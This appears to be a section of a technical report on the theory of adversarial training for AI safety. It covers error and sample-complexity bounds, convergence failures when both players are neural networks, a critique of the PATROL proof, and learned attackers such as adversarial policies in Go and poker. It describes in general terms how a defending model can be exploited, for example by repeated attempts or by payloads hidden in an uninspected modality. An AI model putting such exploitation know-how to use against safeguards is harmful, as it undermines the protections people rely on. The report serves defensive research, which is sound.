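$$L\le2\varepsilon+\gamma L,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad L\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

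Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove this bound on the way to their main results.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2. If the game has one final payoff between −1 and 1, the bound covers the whole payoff range, so it guarantees nothing.

Some games attain this bound. Suppose the defender chooses each round between an action with reward 0.02 and one with reward 0, and the attacker has no influence. With $\gamma=0.99$, always taking the better action gives a discounted return of 2, and the true entries for the two actions are 2 and 1.98. Errors of 0.01 in opposite directions make both entries 1.99. The defender may then break the tie in favor of the worse action every round, for a return of 0.

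Short games fare much better. If play always ends within $T$ rounds, the losses add up to at most

$$2\varepsilon\left(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right).$$

For the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the bound is 0.19 for ten rounds and 0.02 for one. The one-round bound, $2\varepsilon$, is useful.

The repeated inspection game shows how the loss arises when the defender has to randomize. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true entries are −4.5 when the defender inspects the right place and −5.5 when it doesn't. Suppose every entry is off by 0.1, as follows.

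| | Payload in text | Payload in image |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects text | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Defender inspects image | −5.6 | −4.4 |

Solving this table gives a policy that inspects the text 60% of the time and a value of exactly −5, which is the true value of the game. But an attacker who always uses the image succeeds 60% of the time and lowers the defender's expected payoff to −6. The policy is therefore exploitable by 1, half of what the bound allows, even though the learned value is correct. Bai and colleagues regard this gap between learning the value and learning a safe policy as a major difference from single-player learning.

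### The largest error, not the average

The $\varepsilon$ in the bound is the largest error over all states and all pairs of actions, but developers usually measure the average error over test cases. If one entry in Littman's table of 19,000 were wrong by 1 and the rest were exact, the average error would be about 0.00005, while $\varepsilon$ would be 1. An average error of 0.001 over a million prompts can include an error of 1 on a thousand of them, and an attacker can choose to send only those.

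With a single player, errors in unexplored states often do no harm. If the player has learned accurate values for every state its own policy visits, the table predicts its results correctly because play never leaves those states. But Anderson and colleagues explain that an opponent can steer play out of the explored region, to states where the table's values are meaningless.

They demonstrated the problem on Atlatl, a war game played on a hexagonal grid, in a scenario with about a billion states. They trained policies for both sides by Q-learning and played them against 16 hand-written opponents. The blue side always did at least as well as its table predicted, but the red side did worse than predicted against some of the 16. When they included those opponents in the exploration, training settled after about 500,000 games, and neither side did worse than predicted against any of them. Training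 took longer, though, and the resulting play was somewhat more conservative.

In a one-round game, a small enough maximum error would certify robustness. Suppose an attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies, with a safe reply scoring 0 and an unsafe one −1. If the learned score for every prompt and reply is off by less than 0.5, every safe reply has a learned score above −0.5 and every unsafe one has a score below it. A defender that always picks the highest-scoring reply is then safe on every prompt that has a safe reply. The formula only converts a bound on the table's error into a guarantee for the policy, so someone must separately prove that the bound holds for every prompt and every reply.

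### How many samples does it take?

Theorists measure the difficulty of learning a game by the number of samples needed to reach a given exploitability $\delta$. Lee's bound for minimax-Q, from the previous section, concerns the error in the table. To turn it into a bound on exploitability, we have to set $\varepsilon=\delta(1-\gamma)/2$, and the number of samples becomes proportional to

$$\frac{N^4}{\delta^2(1-\gamma)^8},$$

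again apart from a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the number of entries.

Other methods have far better bounds. Zhang and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions. Their method queries every combination equally often, records how frequently each next state comes up, and solves the resulting estimated game. Let $n_S$, $n_A$ and $n_O$ be the numbers of states, defender actions and attacker actions. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the method needs about

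$$\frac{n_S\,n_A\,n_O}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\delta^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is for a policy taken directly from the solution of the estimated game, by a solver whose policies change only slightly when the estimates do. If the defender instead reads its policy off the estimated Q, the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ comes in and the exponent of $1-\gamma$ rises from 3 to 5.

For a game with 19,000 entries, like Littman's, the formula gives 1.9 billion samples at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, or 190 billion if the policy is derived from Q. Littman trained each policy for a million steps.

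Bai and colleagues don't use a simulator. Their two players learn by playing each other in undiscounted games of $H$ rounds, so they have to reach rarely visited states through play. Their first algorithm, Nash Q-learning, keeps an entry for every combination of state and both players' actions, as minimax-Q does. Their second, Nash V-learning, keeps one value per state and a running record of losses for each of the player's own actions, and shifts probability toward actions with low losses. Such rules work against any sequence of opponent moves, and the amount of play they need doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. The number of games needed therefore grows with the sum of the two players' action counts instead of the product. With 1,000 actions each, the sum is 2,000 and the product is a million.

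| Result | Training needed, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, with a simulator | $n_Sn_An_O/\left((1-\gamma)^3\delta^2\right)$ samples |
| Bai and colleagues, Nash Q-learning | $H^5n_Sn_An_O/\delta^2$ games |
| Bai and colleagues, Nash V-learning | $H^6n_S(n_A+n_O)/\delta^2$ games |
| Lower bound cited by Bai and colleagues | $H^3n_S(n_A+n_O)/\delta^2$ games |

The last row means that for some games of each size, no algorithm can manage with fewer.

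Because correct values don't ensure a safe policy, Bai and colleagues need an extra step to extract one. The final policy draws a past training game at random, plays as the learner played then, and redraws as the game goes on. They call this a certified policy. It resembles a robustness certificate in one respect: the algorithm keeps upper and lower estimates of the value, and the policy's security level has a proven bound. But the bound is on an expected payoff, holds with high probability over the training run, and assumes a finite table. The defender also has to store its policies from every training game.

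Later work has removed some of these drawbacks. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that outputs a single policy that depends only on the current state and round. The algorithm needs about $H^4n_Sn_An_O/\delta^2$ samples, but this holds only when the number of samples exceeds $n_Sn_An_OH^{10}$. For a game of ten rounds, that is ten billion samples for every combination of state and actions.

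Theorists have more or less settled the question for learners with access to a simulator. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) introduced the Q-FTRL algorithm. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples it needs depends on the sum of the players' action counts and is optimal for two-player zero-sum games. For games with a single state, Yuheng Zhang's *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exploitability after $t$ rounds is at most about $\sqrt{d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of actions per player. This bound holds for the current policy at every round, so a developer can deploy the latest version rather than an average over training.

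The table's bounds are too large to be practical for language models if each prompt is a separate state for the defender. The experience they require grows at least in proportion to the number of states, and there are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens. The lower bound describes the hardest games, in which experience in one state reveals nothing about any other. In language, experience with one prompt does carry over to others, and neural networks work because they generalize, but these theorems don't account for that. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) shows that having infinitely many states does not by itself rule out a guarantee. Its method keeps the $1/\delta^2$ rate in games with continuous states, as long as the actions are finite.

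### What the guaranteed payoff means

Even an exact equilibrium policy guarantees only a minimum expected payoff. If the attacker freely chooses the prompt, this minimum holds for each prompt separately, because always sending that prompt is one of the attacker policies the guarantee covers. The payoff is still averaged over the defender's own randomness.

Suppose a safe reply scores 1, an unsafe reply scores −1, and the defender's security level is 0.98. Then each prompt can draw an unsafe reply up to 1% of the time, which a certificate that every input gets a safe reply would rule out. But if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, each prompt scores either 1 or −1, so a security level of 0.98 means that every reply is safe.

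An average score reveals even less about the worst case when part of the input is chosen at random. Suppose a program draws one of 200 topics at random in each training game, and the attacker writes a prompt about it. A defender that always fails on one topic and never on the other 199 averages 0.99. After deployment, attackers choose the topic themselves, so they can always pick the one where the defender fails. The adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues likewise averages over images and takes the worst case only over changes to each image.

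Discounting also gives late failures less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, an unsafe reply 100 rounds into a conversation counts only 37% as much as one at the start.

A high guaranteed minimum also requires a game that the defender can do well in, and the inspection game is not one. The defender's optimal strategy there is to choose by a fair coin, which misses half of all payloads even when the attacker always uses the text. A defender that adapted would soon stop that attacker every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a sacrifice of rationality, because minimax-Q plays the equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit. In games small enough for a table, the upper and lower estimates in Nash Q-learning at least let a developer check whether the game's value is good for the defender.

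Finally, the guarantee holds only for the game the developer specified. It no longer applies if attackers have actions that the game leaves out, if the payoff doesn't measure what the developer cares about, or if the transitions are wrong. Mistakes in the transitions are easy to overlook. Suppose training treats each conversation as a complete game, with payoff −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 otherwise, and the defender's security level is −0.01. A real attacker whose prompt fails can send it again in a new conversation. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. In a game that allowed those hundred attempts and ended at the first unsafe reply, the same defender would have a security level of about −0.63 or worse, before discounting.

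## Do the convergence results hold when both players are neural networks?

Minimax-Q's convergence proof assumes a finite table, infinitely many visits to every entry, and an update that solves a small game exactly. Systems that train language models against each other meet none of these conditions. The training may still work, but any guarantee has to come from a different theorem. Several theorems cover networks or policy updates, but each makes strong assumptions of its own.

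### Coverage

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. At a billion prompts a second, trying each one once would take about $3\times10^{30}$ years. The theorem requires visiting each prompt infinitely many times with every possible reply.

Actual training runs are tiny by comparison. Liu and colleagues start from 26,000 seed prompts, which the attacker rewrites, and *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from 30,000. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains for at most 1,000 steps with 32 seeds per step and two attacks per seed, or at most 64,000 attack prompts.

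Part of the gap is deliberate, because Paulus and colleagues penalize the attacker for diverging from its starting model. The penalty keeps the search within readable text, and they leave gibberish to other defenses. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it excludes nearly all of the $10^{47}$ prompts from the search, because nearly all of them are gibberish.

Developers count on the network to generalize from the prompts it has seen, so the question is what errors it makes on unseen prompts and how those errors affect further training.

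### A network instead of a table

Changing one entry of a table doesn't change the others. In a network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so an update for one prompt also changes the values of others. This lets networks generalize, but it also means the contraction argument no longer holds.

A well-known two-state example shows how. All payoffs are 0, both states lead to state 2, and the players' moves have no effect, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single weight $w$ and estimates the two values as $w$ and $2w$. If $w=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the target for both states is $0.9\times2=1.8$. The new weight $w'$ that minimizes $(w'-1.8)^2+(2w'-1.8)^2$ is 1.08. The error grows by 8% each round, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times its initial size. With a table, it would shrink by at least 10% each round.

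The targets (1.8, 1.8) don't have the form $(w,2w)$, so each fit has to compromise, and the compromise raises the estimate for state 2, which is used to compute the next targets. This happens even though coverage is even, with every fit using both states equally, and the learner can represent the correct answer exactly with $w=0$.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, rule out this kind of failure by assumption. Their algorithm, Minimax-DQN, replaces the table in minimax-Q with a deep network. A frozen copy of the network estimates values at each next state, and a linear program solves the game those values define. The learner then fits the main network to the resulting targets by least squares. Their theorem covers a simplified version that draws fresh, independent samples for every fit. The theorem assumes the targets are always smooth functions,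 which large enough networks can approximate closely.

Let $Q_K$ be the true payoffs when the defender plays the policy learned after $K$ fits and the attacker plays a best response to it. If each fit uses $n$ samples, then

$$\|Q^*-Q_K\|_{1,\nu}\le C\,\frac{\phi\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,n_An_O\,(\log n)^{c}\,n^{-(1-\alpha)/2}+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max}.$$

The left side is the gap averaged over starting states and first moves drawn from a distribution $\nu$. On the right, $C$ and $c$ are constants. The first term contains the approximation error and the data coverage, and the last term vanishes as $K$ grows.

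The approximation error enters through $\alpha$. In the single-player version of the argument, the average squared error of one fit is at most

$$4\,\mathrm{dist}^2+C'\,V_{\max}^2\,\frac{\log N}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the largest distance between any possible target and the nearest network, $N$ measures how many different networks the learner can choose from, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. A bigger network reduces the first term and increases the second. Fan and colleagues let the network grow with $n$ so that the two shrink together. For targets that depend on $d$ inputs and have only the most basic kind of smoothness, the error then falls as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data for 10 inputs and $5\times10^{30}$ times as much for 100. The rate is much better if the targets are built from simple pieces that each depend on a few inputs, but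 nobody has shown this for the payoffs of a conversation.

The coefficient $\phi$ measures coverage by comparing the training data with every distribution of states and moves that the two players could produce. If the attacker can always steer play to a prompt that training draws with probability $p$, then $\phi$ is at least $1/\sqrt p$ in a discrete version of the condition. With $10^{47}$ prompts, some prompt must have a probability of $10^{-47}$ or less, so $\phi$ is at least $3\times10^{23}$. If training never draws the prompt, $\phi$ is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The bound also includes a factor equal to the number of action pairs, which is about $10^{94}$ if prompts and replies of ten tokens each count as actions.

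Even a small bound wouldn't give a worst-case guarantee, because the quantity it bounds is an average. Fan and colleagues also assume that every fit finds the best possible weights, because they study only the statistics.

Other work on deep versions is even narrower. Lee reports that Zhu and Zhao also combined minimax-Q with deep networks but proved convergence only for the tabular version. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends its analysis to a neural minimax-Q in which both players follow a given policy while learning.

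### The algorithms in use

None of these theorems would cover current language-model systems anyway, because those systems don't use minimax-Q. Most use policy-gradient methods, which sample replies and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Wen and colleagues use one called GRPO. It scores a group of replies to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

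Four replies with scores 1, 1, 1 and −1 get advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the update mainly makes the bad reply less likely. If all four score 1, every advantage is 0 and the defender learns nothing from the prompt, even if a fifth reply would have been harmful. Liu and colleagues use a related method, Re++, which compares rewards across a batch, separately for each role.

Paulus and colleagues use preference losses instead. A judge picks the better of two replies, and the update makes that reply more likely relative to the other while keeping the model close to the starting model.

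None of these methods takes a minimum over the attacker's actions, so the defender improves only against the attacks it encounters in training. The contraction proof does not show whether these include the worst ones.

The developers don't claim convergence. Wen and colleagues write that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and Liu and colleagues concede that reaching it is hard in practice. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium, but they assume the learner can freely set each output's probability separately. Their game also isn't zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee wouldn't apply to its equilibrium.

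### Learning in circles

Two learners that keep adapting to each other can cycle instead of converging, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the attacker starts with rock, the defender learns paper. The attacker then switches to scissors, the defender switches to rock, the attacker switches to paper, the defender switches to scissors, and the attacker returns to rock. Over a full cycle, the defender plays each move a third of the time, which matches the equilibrium mixture. But its policy at any moment is a single move, which a new attacker could beat every time. Developers who stop training and deploy the latest version get one of these single-move policies.

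Smoother learning rules also cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of them, in which each player shifts probability toward actions that have done well so far. One member of the family makes an action's probability grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixtures, $u(x,y)$ the defender's expected payoff and $v$ the value of the game. Measure the defender's distance from the equilibrium mixture $x^*$ by

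$$D(x^*,x)=\sum_i x^*_i\log\frac{x^*_i}{x_i},$$

and the attacker's likewise. If the equilibrium uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors, the distances change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(x^*,x)=u(x,y)-v,\qquad\frac{d}{dt}D(y^*,y)=v-u(x,y).$$

When the defender is winning, it moves away from equilibrium exactly as fast as the attacker approaches it, so their total distance from it never changes. In rock-paper-scissors, this keeps the product of the players' six move probabilities constant. If both players start at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the product is 0.00098. At equilibrium it would be 0.00137, so the players never reach equilibrium.

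Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that, from almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. This holds for every rule in the family, even if the players use different ones. The average policy still approaches equilibrium, so a measure based on averages would not reveal this recurrence. Their analysis is in continuous time, which, if anything, favors the learners. In a game with payoff $xy$, where the defender controls $x$ and the attacker controls $y$, the equilibrium is at (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step.

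Training can also diverge if it starts from a bad point. In a linear-quadratic game, the state responds linearly to the players' moves and the costs are squares. Suppose a controller shrinks a deviation $x$ to $0.7x$ each step, and an attacker adds a push $w$ and scores $x^2-5w^2$ per step, without discounting. By pushing with $w=0.4x$, the attacker makes the deviation grow by 10% per step and still scores above zero each time. Its total score is unbounded, so it has no best response, and training it destabilizes the system. The attacker's total would stay bounded if the controller shrank deviations to $0.5x$, even though both controllers are stable without an attacker. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in 2020 that robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which alternates between training a controller and training an attacker that disturbs it, can destabilize linear-quadratic systems.

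### The hardness of finding an equilibrium

A better algorithm may not avoid these problems. In a one-round game, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so a linear program finds the equilibrium quickly. With neural networks, the payoff isn't linear in the weights, nor is it concave in the defender's weights and convex in the attacker's, which would also make the problem manageable.

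As a result, two fixed networks may have no equilibrium. Suppose the defender picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the attacker picks $y$ in the same range, and the defender's payoff is $(x-y)^2$. Whatever $x$ is, an attacker who matches it holds the defender to 0. But the attacker's best fixed choice, 1/2, only holds the defender to 1/4, so the two calculations from the start of this report give different values. To secure an average of 1/4, the defender has to pick 0 or 1 with equal probability. For networks, this means keeping two sets of weights and choosing between them at random.

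Theorists therefore often settle for a local version, a point where, judging by the slopes, neither player can gain noticeably by making a small change to its own numbers. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that even finding such a point is PPAD-hard in general when the players' allowed choices depend on each other. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast method, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is among the hardest of them. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard in the more natural case, where each player chooses freely from its own range. Unless every PPAD problem has a fast solution, no algorithm can find these points in time that grows only polynomially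 with the accuracy required.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni connect this to cycling. In ordinary training, a single network's loss tends to fall, which gives the process a direction. With two opposed players, there is in general no quantity that tends to fall in this way.

These are worst-case results, and particular games can be much easier. Ordinary network training is also hard in the worst case, but it works well enough. A bigger concern for safety is that the local target is weak. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, any point with $x=y$ passes the standard first-order test because both slopes are zero there, but the defender's payoff is 0, the lowest possible.

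### Regularization, averaging and populations

Penalties can stop the cycling. In the game with payoff $xy$, if each player incurs a penalty of 0.1 times the square of its own number, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1.5% per step instead of growing, with the same step size.

But the penalty usually moves the equilibrium. In the inspection game, suppose the defender starts with a policy that inspects the text 70% of the time and the attacker starts with a 50/50 policy. Each player's penalty is proportional to how far it moves from its starting policy, measured by the same $D$ as above. With a penalty weight of 1, the defender settles on inspecting the text 66.5% of the time, which is exploitable by 0.165. With a weight of 0.1, the figures are 50.8% and 0.008. Language-model training uses penalties of this kind, so even perfect convergence would lead to the equilibrium of the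 penalized game rather than that of the original game.

An algorithm can also lower the penalty gradually, and this has led to real progress on last-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the current policy rather than an average. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, gives an algorithm for two players who learn from a single run of play without seeing each other's actions. Its penalty keeps every action's probability above zero, and decreases more slowly when the value estimates lag behind. The sum of both players' possible gains from switching policy is at most about

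$$\frac{(n_A+n_O)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,(t+1)^{1/4}}$$

after $t$ rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving this gap takes 16 times as many rounds. The best earlier result under the same conditions, by Cai and colleagues in 2023, needed more than 500 times as many.

The theorem still requires finitely many states, and the expected time to get from any state to any other must be at most $L$ whatever policies the players use. If each prompt is a state, an attacker who always sends the same prompt violates this second condition. The bound is also loose for small games. For the repeated inspection game with $\gamma=0.9$, the bound falls to 1, on a payoff scale of 10, only after about 250 billion rounds.

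Averaging is another remedy. In rock-paper-scissors, the average policy is safe even though the current one never is. Averaging policies means drawing one of the old networks at random, but developers usually average the networks' weights instead, which can produce quite different behavior. Weight averaging still seems to help. Paulus and colleagues generate their training data with a moving average of the weights, and when they switched this off, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. They suggest that the average keeps the models from overfitting to recent changes. They also tried GRPO, which was visibly unstable in their runs and ended at 14.9%, though they acknowledge that better tuning might fix this.

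A third approach is to keep a population of opponents. The double-oracle method, which policy-space response oracles (PSRO) adapt to neural networks, works as follows:

1. Keep a list of policies for each player and fill in a table of how they score against each other.
2. Solve the table for its equilibrium mixtures.
3. Train a new best response to each player's mixture and add it to the opponent's list.
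4. Stop when no best response improves on the table's value.

In rock-paper-scissors, both lists might start with rock alone. The best response is paper, so both players add it. Paper beats rock, so the new mixture is all paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once all three moves are on the lists, the mixture is one third each. No move improves on it, so the loop ends at the exact equilibrium.

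With exact best responses, this always works in a finite game, but the lists can get very long. In an inspection game with a thousand hiding places, the attacker beats any defender whose list leaves one out, so the loop can't finish until the list includes all thousand. With neural networks, step 3 yields only an approximate best response, so the loop may stop because training failed to find an attack that exists. Some language-model work does use populations, including Wang and colleagues' method against prompt injection, which Liu and colleagues mention.

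### A claimed proof for deep policies

One paper does claim a guarantee for neural networks with no concavity assumption. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, published at the USENIX Security conference, describe the first "provable defense" against adversarial policies, which are attackers trained to beat one particular opponent. Their theorem states that the trained pair $(\pi_*,\mu_*)$ satisfies

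$$V(\pi,\mu_*)-\varepsilon\le V(\pi_*,\mu_*)\le V(\pi_*,\mu)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all }\pi\text{ and }\mu,$$

provided that the learning rate stays within certain limits and the learned value function is smooth. The right half would give the defender a floor against every attacker.

PATROL keeps $K$ pairs of policies. In each round it finds the strongest opponent in the population for each policy, trains the policy against that opponent with a standard policy-gradient method, and refits a value network. At the end it plays all the policies against each other and keeps the strongest for each side.

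The proof tries to show that every update brings the policies closer to an equilibrium. If $g_i$ is the slope of the defender's payoff and $\hat\mu_i$ its strongest opponent in the population, the argument needs

$$\langle g_i,\;\pi_i-\pi_*\rangle\le V(\pi_i,\hat\mu_i)-V(\pi_*,\hat\mu_i).$$

Guo and colleagues take this from an inequality about a single update,

$$\langle g_i,\;\pi_{i+1}-\pi_i\rangle\le V(\pi_{i+1},\hat\mu_i)-V(\pi_i,\hat\mu_i),$$

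but it doesn't follow. The second inequality compares two successive policies, while the first compares the current policy with an equilibrium that may be far away. The first does hold if $V$ is concave in the defender's policy, which is what the theorem was meant to do without. Suppose the defender's payoff has a low peak at 0 and a higher one at 3. From 0.5, the slope leads back toward 0, and the update increases the distance to the best policy.

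The next step also has a gap. The proof considers the point where no policy in the population does better than the current ones, and concludes that the current ones are best responses to each other "with a reasonable large K". This assumes that the population contains the true best responses. If every policy in a rock-paper-scissors population plays rock, none does better than any other, even though paper would beat them all. Further training wouldn't change the policies, because the proof's limit on the learning rate falls to zero at that point.

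Another problem is that Guo and colleagues bound $\varepsilon$, the error in the estimated values, only for the policies that generated the data, but then use the same bound for every policy an attacker might choose. They also rely on the existence of a network that can fit the values closely, but training may not find it.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. In seven toy games, PATROL reached the listed equilibrium every time, while ordinary self-play and an older method often failed to converge. But in one of the two toy games without the convex-concave property, the listed point isn't an equilibrium. The first player picks $x$ between −50 and 50 to minimize $x^3-9x^2-2x^3y^2$, and the listed solution is $x=6$, $y=0$, which gives −108. With $y=0$, the first player does better by choosing $x=-50$, which gives −147,500. PATROL had found a local solution, which is the most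 one could expect from a gradient method.

Guo and colleagues also tested six larger games, including simulated wrestling and StarCraft II, with $K=2$. They trained two kinds of attacker against each finished policy. PATROL's policies lost less often than self-play policies in most games, but took about 1.8 times as long to train. In four games they also simply retrained attacker and defender in turn for ten rounds, and the pair never settled on fixed policies.

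Attackers trained against PATROL's policies won less often than the opponent from PATROL's own training. The PATROL paper interprets this as confirming the guarantee, but it shows that the trained attackers had not found the worst case. An attacker could have used that opponent's policy, so a true best response would win at least as often as that opponent did.

The PATROL paper states that its guarantee doesn't ensure any particular win rate, and in one game PATROL's first player won only 24% of the time against PATROL's own second player. The paper also states that the guarantee doesn't hold in turn-based games, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who writes a prompt and a defender who answers it.

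## Can a learned attacker measure a defender's worst case?

When no theorem guarantees a minimum level of performance for a trained network, a developer can still freeze the defender and train an attacker to beat it, as Littman did with the soccer policies. A successful attack shows only that the defender's worst case is at least as bad as the result against that attacker. In both Go and poker, better attackers have produced worse results for the defender.

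### The one-sided bound

Against a frozen policy $\pi$, the attacker has an ordinary single-player problem. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set up their attacks this way. After the attacker's action $o$ in state $s$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ and the attacker's average reward are

$$T_\pi(s,o,s')=\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,T(s,a,o,s'),\qquad R_\pi(s,o)=-\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a,o).$$

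The attacker can learn by trial and error without knowing either function. An optimal policy for this problem is an exact best response to $\pi$. If the game fits in a table, ordinary Q-learning finds it in the limit. With neural networks, training stops at some attacker $\hat\mu$ that may be far from optimal. But $\hat\mu$ is still one of the policies that the worst case ranges over, so

$$\ell\;\le\;\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;V(\pi,\hat\mu)$$

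for any lower bound $\ell$ that a certificate proves. A better attacker lowers the right-hand number, but the test doesn't show how far it still is from the true minimum.

If the value of the game is known, $v^*-V(\pi,\hat\mu)$ is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. Even without knowing the value, we can conclude that the defender and its training opponent were not at equilibrium if a new attacker holds the defender to a lower payoff than that opponent did.

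### A hiding place the defender never inspects

Suppose the attacker in the inspection game can also hide the payload in an audio file, while the defender still chooses between text and image with equal probability.

| | Payload in text | Payload in image | Payload in audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects text | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Defender inspects image | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An attacker who uses the audio file wins every time, so the policy's security level is −1. In the smaller game, the same policy was an exact equilibrium with a security level of −0.5. A learned attacker that can only write text and images would keep confirming the −0.5 no matter how long it trained.

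In general, if $\mathcal M'$ is a subset of the attacker policies in $\mathcal M$, then

$$\min_{\mu\in\mathcal M'}V(\pi,\mu)\;\ge\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}V(\pi,\mu).$$

Removing attacker actions can make a fixed defender look safer, but not less safe. The same is true of indirect restrictions on the attacker, such as a penalty on unusual text or a limit on conversation length.

The rule applies to the security level. Exploitability can rise or fall, because the value of the game changes too. If the defender could also inspect the audio, its best policy would be to inspect one of the three places at random. The value would then be −2/3, and the coin-toss policy would be exploitable by 1/3. If the defender can't inspect audio, the value is −1 and the coin-toss policy has an exploitability of zero, because no available defense can stop an attack through the audio.

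Poker programs have shown the same weakness. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players may bet any amount up to everything they have. They measured losses in big blinds, the forced bet that starts each hand. One of their test programs calls every bet without looking at its cards. An attacker who may only fold or call breaks even against it. But an attacker who may also raise can wait until all the cards are out and then bet its whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It does this in half of all hands and wins three quarters of them, for an average profit of

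$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)\times200=50$$

big blinds per hand.

A much more serious program used a strategy computed for a version of the game with four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Within those four actions, the best possible attacker wins only 0.09 big blinds per hand. Once the attacker could choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds of betting, it won at least 2.4, about 27 times as much. The program responded to any other bet as if it were the most similar bet in the four-action version, and the attacker profited from the difference.

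### Approximate best responses

No-limit hold'em is too big for an exact best response, so Lisý and Bowling used an approximation called local best response. It tracks the probability of each of the defender's 1,326 possible hands, based on how the defender would have bet with that hand. It then chooses the bet that would earn the most if nobody bet again. Because it plays legal poker, its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response.

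All four competition poker programs tested lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to the attack, with 97.5% confidence. A program that folds every hand loses only 0.75. Yet in the 2016 competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in their matches against each other, so those results were almost no guide to how much a program could lose in the worst case.

The same attacker can also produce an uninformative bound. Against the four-action program, using only the same four actions, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09. Because the attacker only approximates a best response, extra options can easily weaken it, which can't happen with an exact best response. It won 1.05 big blinds per hand against the program Hyperborean 2013 when it could only fold or call, but 0.62 with all 56 bets, because it bet too much too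 early. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round before betting, it won 5.06 against the same defender with the same 56 bets, about eight times what it won without that restriction.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. Their attacker searches ahead using the defender's actual policy and evaluates positions with a neural network trained in play against that defender. They tested it against unfinished equilibrium strategies in seven small games where they could compute the defender's worst case exactly. The attacker reached between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value.

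In large games the exact answer isn't available, and the results are less reassuring. Against Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 poker competition, the learned attacker won 1.26 big blinds per hand. Local best response had won 4.02 with hand-tuned restrictions on when it could bet. (Timbers and colleagues had to use a reconstruction of Slumbot, so the comparison is not exact.)

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, at Go. At first the attacker won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often to the attacker was the stronger player, winning about 77% of games between the two. Timbers and colleagues then changed only the attacker's training schedule, starting with a defender that hardly searched ahead and gradually increasing its search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman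 Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%, or 65% against AlphaZero at its full search setting.

### Games small enough for an exact answer

In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, each player faces six possible situations with two choices in each, which gives $2^6=64$ deterministic strategies. One of these is always a best response, so trying all 64 gives the exact worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this calculation to compare three learning methods, one of which stalled at an exploitability of 0.33, summed over both players. The calculation exposed a fault in that method's training opponents. The program had computed them as best responses while treating every hidden card as equally likely, whatever the other player had bet.

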